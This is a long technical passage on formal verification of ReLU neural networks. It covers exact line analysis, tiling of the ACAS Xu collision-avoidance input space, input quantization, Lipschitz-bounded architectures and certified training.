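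Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the worst case allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random weights and biases, the average number of pieces on a given segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They also counted pieces during training on MNIST, along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it for 20 epochs. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each would therefore have a few hundred pieces along such a line, compared with a worst-case limit of 65³ = 274,625. The theorem applies only to random networks, so the evidence for trained ones is experimental.

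ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons, but it took over an hour on large networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute this to those networks' very large max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group. ExactLine has to cut the segment wherever a different value becomes the largest. Storing all the neurons' values at thousands of cuts can take hundreds of gigabytes, so the program works through the segment in parts.

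### What the lines showed in trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft in a head-on encounter and found a stretch where the network advised "strong left" in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised "weak left". The finite set of samples they compared against missed this stretch. Along lines in other directions, they also found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could make the network advise a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

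ExactLine can also measure the error of methods that rely on sampling. Integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributed to a classification by averaging the network's slope along the line from a black image to the photograph, usually at 20 to 1,000 sample points. The slope is constant on each piece, so ExactLine can compute the average exactly. The table shows results for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The times come from a later version of the program, described in *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021).

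| Network | Average number of pieces | Seconds per line | Average error of the sampled method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Medium | 3,579 | 1.8 | 24% |
| Big | 14,065 | 6.2 | 45% |

Before this, nobody could tell how large these errors were, but they turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. With the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half weight, getting the error below 5% took an average of 92 samples on the small and medium networks and 223 on the large one. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

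Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a well-known explanation of adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2015 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so that near a given image, many tiny pixel changes in the direction of the slope add up to a large change in the output. The fast gradient sign method uses this idea to create adversarial images. It computes the slope at the original image, then shifts each pixel up or down by the same small amount, depending on the sign of the slope for that pixel.

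The segment between the original image and its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, so the network was not exactly linear near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that normally trained networks had more pieces per unit of length in the adversarial direction than in a random one, by a median factor of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

A network can have many kinks and still keep nearly the same slope, so the number of pieces alone does not show how close it is to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the slope at the original image with the slopes on the other pieces, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average. This is strong evidence that these networks are not nearly linear. It does not explain why adversarial inputs exist, though, and the attack still succeeded on these images using only the slope at each original image.

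They then looked at networks trained to resist such attacks. The median number of pieces per unit of length was 2.5 to 3.4 times as high in normal networks as in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses guaranteed output bounds like those verifiers compute. Networks trained on adversarial images had fewer pieces than normal networks on CIFAR-10 but slightly more on MNIST. The paper's general conclusion that adversarial training makes networks more linear therefore fits only some of its data.

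### Inputs beside the line

A line has no volume, so an input drawn at random from the whole space will almost certainly not lie on it. Nor does a proof for the line restrict what happens next to it. Consider the network

f(x, y) = x + 1000·ReLU(y − 0.001).

On the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the network's output equals x, so its slope is 1. But if y increases from 0 to 0.01, the output rises by 9.

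A Lipschitz constant can extend the proof from a line to the points near it, just as it does around a single data point, but covering the whole space would still take many lines. In the sine example with five inputs, a grid needed 666 points along each axis. Replacing the points along one axis with parallel lines would still leave 666⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ lines to check.

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur extended their method from lines to flat two-dimensional slices, where the pieces are polygons instead of segments. They fixed three of the collision-avoidance network's five inputs and varied the other two, which give the intruder's position. Each of the eight slices they tried had 30,000 to 40,000 pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly took 39 to 47 seconds to bound a slice divided into 55 × 55 boxes, and its picture of the decision boundaries was only approximate. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried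 more dimensions, but keeping track of all the faces, edges and corners of the pieces took too much computation.

### Lines in latent space

Whether a straight line is worth checking depends on what the inputs mean. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a small network that assesses loan applicants by age and income. Every point on the line from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000 is a realistic applicant, because the line describes a plausible ten years of someone's life.

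Checking every point on the line between two inputs is usually not useful when the inputs are photographs. For example, averaging the pixels of a photograph of a face turned left and its mirror image gives the halfway point, which shows two faint, overlapping faces. No camera would take such a picture, so it hardly matters how a classifier labels it. Checking a larger region doesn't help, because any box that contains both photographs also contains their average.

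In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) instead drew the line in the latent space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called its encoding, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. In a well-trained autoencoder, decoding the points on a straight line from the encoding of a face to that of its mirror image produces pictures of a head gradually turning. The decoder and classifier together form one ReLU network, so ExactLine can follow the line through both.

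Decoders can cut the segment into too many pieces to store. Mirman and colleagues therefore developed ApproxLine, which replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original segment, and a box gets the total weight of the pieces it replaces. ApproxLine then uses interval arithmetic to pass the boxes through the remaining layers. This loses the outputs' exact positions within each box but preserves how much of the segment the box represents.

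At the end, ApproxLine computes a guaranteed range for the fraction of the segment that has a given property, such as being classified as "bald". The lower limit includes the parts of the exact pieces that have the property, plus the boxes that lie entirely inside the region where the property holds. The upper limit also includes boxes that lie partly inside that region.

For example, using the exact cuts, we find that the bump network's output is at or below 2 on about 95% of the segment from 0 to 1. Now suppose we replace the two steep pieces with a single box after the hidden layer. The box has a weight of 0.2, and interval arithmetic bounds its output within [−3.6, 4.6], so we can't tell how much of it stays at or below 2. The other pieces, with a total weight of 0.8, stay at or below 2 everywhere, so we can guarantee only that the share is between 80% and 100%.

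Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the network that detects the attributes had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching labels, they computed lower and upper bounds on the average fraction of the segment on which the detected attributes stay the same. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took less than 30 seconds to compute. The exact method, which doesn't use boxes, often ran out of memory on a GPU with 12 GB.

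Random sampling can't guarantee a range, and it often reached the 60-second time limit before it could give an equally narrow one with 99.99% confidence. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because Mirman and colleagues recorded every timeout as a range from 0 to 1, although the samples taken by then would have supported a narrower range.

They also turned a head from one side to the other, using four different autoencoders. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the head, so ideally none should change. Even with the worst autoencoder, they proved that 32 attributes stayed the same along the whole segment. In another test, they gradually added a moustache to a face and proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", never changed. The "no beard" attribute stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. That change may not be a mistake, since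 a moustache is closely related to a beard.

A later version of this work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), introduced GenProve, a verifier for changes such as a person's age or hair colour. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) also uses generative models to define which inputs to verify, because the usual regions do not capture such changes efficiently.

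A line in latent space makes the proof depend on a second network, the decoder. If an attribute changes along the line, the detector may have made a mistake, or the decoder may have produced a different face. The proof also covers only images that the decoder produces. Even the endpoints are reconstructions, so the original photographs may lie outside the proof. However realistic the images are, they form a one-dimensional path, and a slight change in lighting is enough to leave it.

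## Covering a whole input space with proved regions

Boxes have volume, so boxes laid side by side can fill an input space. If a verifier proves a property for every box, it has proved the property for every allowed input. This is practical when a network has few inputs and each input has a fixed range. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks from earlier sections meet both conditions, and researchers have used them as a test case since 2017.

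### A lookup table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft) tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Every second it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed a score in advance for each advisory in each situation on a grid, and stored the scores in lookup tables. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

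The tables take up too much memory for many aircraft computers. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes how Julian and colleagues compressed two gigabytes of tables into 45 small networks that need 2.4 megabytes. Pagetti (2023) reports a reduction from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and 13,305 weights and biases, which gives the 2.4-megabyte total at four bytes per number.

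According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, two quantities decide which network to use: the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) and the previous advisory (five values). The other five quantities are the inputs:

| Input | Range | One twelfth of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 5,063 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | −180° to 180° | 30° |
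| Heading of the intruder | −180° to 180° | 30° |
| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 92 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s |

The table entries are the training points. A real encounter almost never falls exactly on one, so nearly all the inputs the networks receive in use lie between training points.

### A quarter of a million boxes

MathWorks tiled the input space of one of the 45 networks by dividing each input's range into 12 equal parts, which gives 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes. The last column of the table above lists their side lengths. For each box, the program ran the network at the centre, noted the advisory, and tried to prove that the network gives the same advisory everywhere in the box. Checking all the boxes took 16.1 seconds. The program succeeded for 88,334 boxes, or 35.5%, found no violations, and left 160,498 boxes unproven.

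Some boxes must violate the property. In MathWorks' simulated encounter with an intruder from the left, the same network goes from clear of conflict to weak right, then strong right, then strong left. A box in which the advisory changes cannot keep one label, as the property requires. The program found no violations only because it failed to settle those boxes.

For the same reason, the proved share can never reach 100%, however small the boxes are. The decision boundaries are four-dimensional surfaces in a five-dimensional space. With n divisions per input, they cross roughly n⁴ of the n⁵ boxes, so the share of boxes they cross shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Going from 12 to 24 divisions would at best halve that share and would require 32 times as many boxes, though at the same speed this would still take only about nine minutes. A program could save some of this work by subdividing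 only the unproven boxes.

The 35.5% is a share of volume, which is a poor measure of how much has been achieved. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows that the value of a verified region for a statistical guarantee depends on how likely real inputs are to fall inside it, as well as on the network's error on a random sample. A region where the intruder is 50,000 feet away may have the same volume as one where it is 2,000 feet away but differ greatly in importance.

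All 88,334 proved boxes have the label "clear of conflict", so MathWorks has no proof for any box where the network's output at the centre is a turn. The proved boxes probably cover the easy part of the problem, since the table advises "clear of conflict" in 95% of situations beyond 10,000 feet but only 15% below 5,000 feet.

### Pairs on either side of a border

Showing stability requires limits on the scores instead of the labels. MathWorks computed a lower and an upper limit on all five scores in every box, which took 28.3 seconds. Two inputs in the same box can't differ in any score by more than the gap between that score's limits. But two inputs can be very close and still lie in different boxes, and then no single box limits the difference between their scores.

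When the network has a single input, a second row of boxes solves the problem. If the boxes have width w and the second row is shifted by w/2, any two points at most w/2 apart share a box in one of the rows. If a border of the original row separates the points, both lie within w/2 of it, so the shifted box centred on that border contains both. Otherwise, an original box contains both.

With five inputs, borders may separate the pair in any combination of directions. The tiling needs a copy for each combination, which makes 2⁵ = 32 lattices, including the original. Each input has 12 original intervals and 11 shifted ones, one for each interior border, giving 23⁵ = 6,436,343 boxes. MathWorks bounded this many boxes in 480.7 seconds. The proof then holds for pairs that differ by at most half a box width in every input, which is about 2,500 feet in distance, 15° in each angle, and 46 and 50 ft/s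 in the two speeds.

The text describes shifts of half a box, but in the code printed with the example, the function `latticeSet` shifts by a whole box width. Each shifted box then lands exactly on an original one, so the program bounds the same boxes repeatedly and leaves pairs of points on opposite sides of a border uncovered. The largest score difference was the same for 32 lattices as for one, as it must be when the extra lattices contain no new boxes. Halving the shift in the code fixes the error.

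The original lattice gives a global guarantee on its own, though a looser one. If two points differ by at most one box width in every input dimension, the straight segment between them crosses at most one border per dimension. That is at most five borders, so the segment passes through at most six boxes. If each score varies by at most δ within any box, it changes by at most 6δ along the segment.

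Neither approach compares the two ends of an angle's range. Directions of −180° and 180° both mean the intruder is directly behind, but the network receives two very different numbers. An engineer who wants the scores to agree at both ends has to check that separately.

### A δ of 205,590

The largest score difference that MathWorks could not rule out within a box was about 205,590. Whether this is large depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between the two versions of these networks in circulation. The yearly verification competition uses a version that subtracts 7.52 from each score and divides the result by 373.95. MathWorks uses the version without rescaling, so its δ is in the original units and would be about 550 in the competition's units.

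The costs in the ACAS Xu tables are multiples of one half, stored in 16 bits, so any two costs differ by less than 32,768. The proved limit is valid, but if the network's scores are in the same units, it has no practical value because it allows a change more than six times as large as any difference between costs the table could contain.

Part of the 205,590 limit may be a real change in the scores and part is probably slack in the bound, so the limit isn't evidence that the network is unstable, either. It comes from the worst of all the boxes, and a box that spans 5,063 feet and 30° in two angles is a very large region for bound propagation. Running the network on many inputs in the worst box would give a lower limit on the real change and show roughly how much of the 205,590 is slack. The separate limits for each box are more informative than their maximum, because an engineer can use them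 to decide where to subdivide.

Smaller boxes would reduce the slack, but a network that copies the table faithfully may still not achieve a small δ. At distances below 5,000 feet, the costs rise quickly from 0 to 15,000, and a network that reproduces them has to change just as quickly. A smooth network would be wrong here, so it makes more sense to compare the network with the table than to measure how little its output changes.

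### Comparing the network with its table, box by box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) compares the network's advisories with the table's, using boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. Training points therefore lie only at the corners of boxes. The network passes on a box if every advisory it gives anywhere in the box is one that the table gives at one of the box's corners.

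In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the remaining boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them. This rule handles the decision boundaries where the constant-label test failed, because it lets the network's advisory change wherever the table's does.

With all five inputs there are about 36.8 million such boxes. (The paper prints 36,784·10⁶. The comma must be a decimal comma, because the total is exactly 121 times the 304,000 boxes below.) Damour and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, and considered only aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. That leaves distance and two angles, which give 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They justify the fixed speeds by saying that this is the worst case most of the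 time and that slower aircraft get similar advice. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove the result for other speeds.

They also trained their own networks, using the entire table and no held-out test data. They encouraged overfitting, which is ordinarily a problem, because the table is all there is to learn. Networks that learned the costs did better than networks that learned the advisories directly.

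DeepPoly checked all the boxes first, in 14 to 16 minutes per network. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided, which took between 48 and 63 hours. DeepPoly succeeded quickly where the network's outputs for the advisories were far apart, but failed where they were close together. The slow cases were mostly situations in which the drone has to turn, and MathWorks' proofs had the same gap.

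Storing two opposite corners of a three-dimensional box takes 24 bytes, so we can estimate how many boxes failed from the memory they take up. For the older networks, which Katz and colleagues had verified, the failed boxes take up 974 kilobytes, so about 40,000 boxes failed, or 13%. For each of the two new networks, they take up about 4 kilobytes, so about 170 failed, or less than 0.06%. One of the new networks has the same six layers of 50 neurons as the older ones, so the improvement came from the training or its data, not from a larger network.

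Damour and colleagues then built a system that doesn't depend on the network being right everywhere. In flight, a checking module finds the box containing the current situation. If that box passed, the network gives the advisory; otherwise, the system looks it up in a small extract of the original table, which they call the safety net. Pagetti describes it as a backup for the places where the networks do not replicate the table well.

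An unproven box may contain a dangerous advisory if the network runs alone, but with the table as a fallback it only takes up some memory. An engineer could therefore skip the complete solvers, send every box that DeepPoly left undecided to the table, and finish in a quarter of an hour. Running the complete solvers takes two more days and only makes the extract smaller. For all five inputs, DeepPoly would take about 30 hours on the same machine and the complete solvers eight to ten months, if the boxes were no harder than those in the three-dimensional slice.

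At the two speeds Damour and colleagues checked, their system's outputs are guaranteed to be exactly those of the table in boxes whose corners all agree. They claim this guarantee for the other boxes too, which is too strong. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner of a box and "strong right" at another, a network that swaps the two still passes, because both advisories are in T. One could easily close part of this gap by also running the network at every table entry, which requires no verifier.

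### What the table means between its entries

The table does not specify the correct advisory at a point between entries, so the test also has to assume one. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* explains that the original system interpolates by averaging the values stored at the surrounding grid points, weighted by closeness, and then picks the best advisory from the averaged values.

Interpolation can produce an advisory that no corner gives. Take two neighbouring table entries with these costs:

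| | First entry | Second entry | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Weak left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong left | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The advisory is clear of conflict at the first entry and strong left at the second, but the interpolated table gives weak left halfway between them. That seems a sensible compromise, and a network that reproduced the interpolated costs perfectly would give it too. But that network would fail the test of Damour and colleagues, because weak left is not in T. The failure does no harm in their system because the fallback takes over. Still, a proof of correctness depends on the rule for filling in the target function between table entries, and two reasonable rules give different results here.

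### New data where a proof fails

A table gives the true output only at its grid points. But if engineers can compute the target function at any input, they can add data where it is needed. Clavière, Kirov and Cofer, of the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, base a verification method on this.

Their motive comes from the rules for aviation software. Engineers normally measure how much of a program's structure their tests have exercised, so that they can catch unintended code. Cofer (2023) points out that this does not work for a neural network, because 100% coverage is too easy to reach and still doesn't reveal unintended behavior or gaps in the data. For example, the program that evaluates the bump network consists of a few multiplications, additions and ReLUs. Two test inputs on opposite sides of every kink exercise all of these operations, but neither input falls on the spike.

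Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes the replacement, which divides the input space into regions of various sizes. For each region, a solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point. The solver is based on abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic and DeepPoly. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data in that region, divides the region more finely and tries again, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data low. Clavière demonstrated the method on a network that performs an avionics function. It is meant for functions with few inputs, all bounded.

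As with the earlier error bounds, the solver also needs a limit on the target, such as K_target. If a region with one input has width w and true outputs a and b at its ends, the true output in the region lies between

(a + b − K_target·w)/2 and (a + b + K_target·w)/2.

In one example, the ramp network has a target that equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, with K_target = 2 and a required error threshold of 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the true output lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and the network's output lies between 0 and 1, so the error could be as large as 1.5 and the proof fails. The engineer therefore obtains the true output at x = 0.5, which is 0.5. The error on each half could still be as large as 0.75, so the engineer obtains the true outputs at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, which are 0.25 and 0.75. The error on each quarter is then at most 0.375, which completes the proof.

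If the network has a spike of height 2 at x = 0.4, narrow enough to be zero at all five data points, it outputs 2.4 there, although the true output can't exceed 0.625 between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof for this region must fail, because sound bounds on the network's output include the spike however narrow it is. Splitting the region further locates the spike more precisely, and the other three regions need no more work.

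Each region needs only as much data as its own proof requires. This is the advantage over the uniform grids of the earlier error bounds, where the steepest slope anywhere determined the spacing of the data everywhere. If the network or the target is steep throughout, the method still ends up with a fine grid.

The regions can be balls instead of boxes. *LEVIS* (El Hajj Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for balls that contain no counterexample. One version looks for a single large ball, and another collects many balls to cover as much of the safe input space as it can. *LEVIS* runs up to six times faster by replacing some of the yes-or-no switches in the mixed-integer program with a different kind of constraint. In experiments, the result stayed within 0.004 of the true optimum.

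Even a small error of this kind can invalidate a proof. If a ball's radius is set using the distance to the nearest counterexample, but the solver returns a slightly more distant one, the ball is too large and contains a counterexample. The paper also works out the conditions under which the solver's answer is the true optimum, and the ball is proved only when they hold.

### Two copies of the network

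All these methods first prove something about each region, then use it to reach a statement about pairs of inputs. The two-copy encoding of Katz and colleagues instead represents both inputs in a single problem. It uses two copies of the network with the same weights but separate variables, and linear constraints keep their inputs within ε of each other. The solver looks for a pair whose outputs differ by more than δ. If none exists, the network is globally stable for that ε and δ. The encoding doesn't tile the input space, so there are no region borders to handle.

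The combined problem requires a much larger search. For an ACAS Xu network, it has 10 input variables and 600 ReLU neurons instead of 5 and 300, and in the worst case the number of on-off patterns rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. Both input points also range over the whole input space, where few neurons are always on or always off.

A verifier can prove a much tighter bound if it uses the connection between the copies. For the ramp network with ε = 0.1, bounding each copy separately shows only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the two could differ by 1. The bound would be the same for any ε. But the verifier can also use the fact, as LipSDP does, that each neuron's change after ReLU lies between 0 and its change before ReLU. If x exceeds x′ by 0.1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) each rise by something between 0 and 0.1, so their difference changes by at most 0.1. This proves the best possible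 δ for the entire input space in one step.

For the bump network between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 20) = 4.1, while bounding the copies separately gives 2.5 at best. The true value is 2.1. To get there, the verifier can split on ReLU(x − 0.5) in both copies, which makes four cases:

- **Off in both copies.** Only ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.4) can change, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.1.
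- **On in both copies.** ReLU(x − 0.4) is on in both copies too, and the outputs differ by at most 1.9.
- **On in one copy and off in the other (two cases).** The inputs lie on either side of 0.5, and both are within 0.1 of it. The spike's other two neurons are then fixed, and the outputs differ by at most 2.1.

Four cases are enough here, where a tiling would need many small boxes. In networks with hundreds of neurons, the number of cases can become unmanageable, and both copies have to be split.

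### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard ensure that the network never receives an input between its training points. They place a rounding step q in front of the network f, so that the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The step replaces each input value with the nearest value in the lookup table. Because the table has finitely many entries, one can verify any property by running the network on all of them.

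Their table has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. The original ACAS Xu table was not available to them for regulatory reasons. They therefore generated a similar one with open-source software and trained two networks on it. They compared their method with ReluVal, a verifier for ordinary networks without rounding, on a single safety property:

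| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 neurons | 7 of 100 neurons |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Time to run all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Time for one property, with rounding | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Time for one property, ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171 s |

Jia and Rinard report a speedup of tens of thousands of times. That is true for the large network, but for the small one the speedup is about 300 times. The two methods also solve different problems, since ReluVal has to account for every real-valued input in the region. Still, Jia and Rinard's method is very fast, checking every property at once in under a second. Using the larger network adds almost no time to their method, whereas it increased ReluVal's time by a factor of 275.

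*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes further advantages of the method. Because it only has to run the network, it works for any architecture and layer type and can use the same graphics hardware as training. Running the actual program also avoids the gap between exact real-number arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic.

The property in the comparison applies when the intruder's direction is between −0.4 and −0.14 radians and the other inputs are within their own limits. Jia and Rinard checked the 60 table entries that satisfy all these limits. But the table's directions are about 0.157 radians apart, and −0.4 is closer to −0.471 than to −0.314, so some inputs inside the region round to table entries outside it. Jia and Rinard's own definition includes every entry that inputs in the region round to, which means those entries need checking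 too and the count rises to 90. Including them takes no extra time because all 860,672 states have already been computed.

Rounding changes the network's behavior. Rounding the bump network's input to 0 or 1 removes the spike, because the network never receives 0.5, but the output now jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5. For ACAS Xu, the directions in the table are 9° apart, so rounding can shift an intruder by 4.5°, which is almost 4,000 feet sideways at a distance of 50,000 feet. The rounded network is constant around most inputs and discontinuous at the borders, so global stability fails for any δ smaller than the largest jump between neighbouring entries. The size of that jump is easy to find by comparing about 100 million pairs of stored outputs.

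Jia and Rinard consider the loss of precision acceptable because Julian and colleagues had found in simulations that the table works well when the system uses the nearest entry. Although the check of the network is complete, it relies on rounding that has only been tested in simulations, which don't cover every case.

The enumeration also lists every state in which the network and the table disagree. For the large network, these are about 12,600 states, or 1.46% of the total. Storing the correct advisories for those states, much like the safety net of Damour and colleagues, would make the system match the rounded table everywhere. That would not prove that the drone stays safe as it follows one advisory after another. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* checks this by extending quantization to the aircraft's changing positions and speeds.

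## Networks built or trained to be smooth

The methods so far try to prove something about a finished network. The proof can take much less computation if engineers plan for it when they design or train the network. They can build the network so that its Lipschitz constant never exceeds a chosen limit, or they can include a verifier's bounds in the training loss.

### Layers with norm 1

If every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, the product of the norms is also at most 1, so the network is 1-Lipschitz (K_net ≤ 1). Multiplying the output by K changes the limit to K. The bound takes no computation and is known before training starts.

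The simplest way to enforce the limit is to divide each weight matrix by its norm during training. In the ramp network, this divides the weights of both layers by √2, so the slope falls from 1 to 0.5, half of what the limit permits. Novello and colleagues explain that the direction one matrix stretches most may not be the direction the next one stretches most, so the true constant can be far below 1.

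Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A penalty during training can push matrices towards orthogonality, but *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that they only get close, so the limit is no longer strict. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) instead repeatedly replaces W with W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). If W stretches some direction by a factor s, the new matrix stretches it by s·(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A factor that starts between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1, so stopping early doesn't break the bound, though the matrix may stretch some directions slightly less than the bound allows.

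### Why ReLU wastes slope

ReLU reduces a network's slope even when the weight matrices are orthogonal. Anil and colleagues proved that a network with norm-1 layers and ReLU activations can have a slope of size 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear. A neuron that is off multiplies its share of the slope by 0, and later layers can't restore it. To keep the slope at 1, every neuron that affects the output would have to stay on, and a ReLU that is always on returns its input unchanged, which makes the network linear.

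The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. Both layers of this network have norm √2, and scaling them to norm 1 gives |x|/2. By the theorem, no deeper ReLU network with norm-1 layers can compute |x| either. The theorem doesn't apply to the ramp, because the ramp's slope is 0 outside the interval from 0 to 1. The ramp can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which uses only the weights 1 and −1, so each layer has norm 1.

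Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the size of the slope. With groups of two, GroupSort returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair. A network can compute |x| by passing x/√2 and −x/√2 to GroupSort, which returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then combine these into |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1.

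The difference grows with the number of inputs. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on a task where the best possible function, a cone with slope 1, scores 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, networks that sort pairs scored 0.87, and networks that sort whole layers scored 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00.

ReLU also works if each layer adds its input back to its result, as residual networks do. For example, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|, because the slope is 1 when the neuron is off and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is on. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks of this kind can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for GroupSort with a different matrix norm, but left open whether it also holds for the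 norm used here.

### A limit that no weight setting can break

Limiting each layer separately is stricter than necessary. In its original form, the ramp network has a constant of 1, but limiting each layer's norm to 1 would exclude it because both layers have norm √2. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, limit the constant of the whole network instead. Training adjusts a set of numbers that can take any value, and a formula turns them into weights that always satisfy the limit.

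With one neuron per layer, such a "sandwich layer" computes

s(x) = √2·cos θ·eᵈ·ReLU(√2·sin θ·e⁻ᵈ·x + b),

where θ, d and b are free. When the neuron is on, the factors eᵈ and e⁻ᵈ cancel and the slope is 2·sin θ·cos θ = sin 2θ. This always lies between −1 and 1.

Two such layers in a row have six free numbers. Suppose training sets θ = 0.7 and d = 3 in the first layer, and θ = 2 and d = −1 in the second. The equivalent ordinary ReLU network has weights 0.045, 76 and −0.217. Its steepest possible slope has size 0.99 × 0.76 ≈ 0.75, despite the large middle weight. If someone trained these three weights directly, raising the first from 0.045 to 0.1 would increase that size to about 1.6. Changing the six free numbers instead can never make the slope steeper than 1.

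In wider layers, cos θ and sin θ become matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Wang and Manchester proved that their formula produces all the networks for which the sound form of LipSDP can prove the chosen limit, and no others. The formula can therefore produce the original ramp network with a limit of 1. It can produce the five-neuron bump network only with a limit of at least 41, the lowest that LipSDP can prove for that network.

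Wang and Manchester trained networks to fit a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, and then searched for the steepest slope each network reached. With the slope limited to 10, the sandwich network reached 94% of the limit, while a network with orthogonal layers reached 64.5%. With a limit of 1, the sandwich network's product of norms was 65.9, so the simple product bound would have been too loose to be useful. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) proposes competing designs but reports that sandwich layers had the best average rank for ordinary accuracy.

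### From a margin to a safe radius

For a classifier with a known constant K, a single run of the network is enough to prove that its label is stable. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the input moves by r, the vector of scores moves by at most K·r. The worst case raises one score and lowers the other by K·r/√2 each, which closes a gap of √2·K·r. The label therefore can't change within a distance of

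margin / (√2·K).

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives its top two classes scores of 2.0 and 1.3, the safe radius is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49. The margin alone does not determine the safe radius, which also depends on the Lipschitz constant K. For one CIFAR-10 photograph in *Lipschitz Thinking*, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but its label changed within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network's label for the same photograph was guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24.

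Training still has to produce large margins. One common loss penalizes every training image whose margin for the correct class is below √2·K·ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to guarantee. Researchers report the certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a safe radius of at least ε.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Certified training keeps the architecture and changes the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the loss at the training points. Adversarial training searches a box around each training point for an input with a high loss and minimizes the loss there, but the search may miss the worst input. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss over the whole box.

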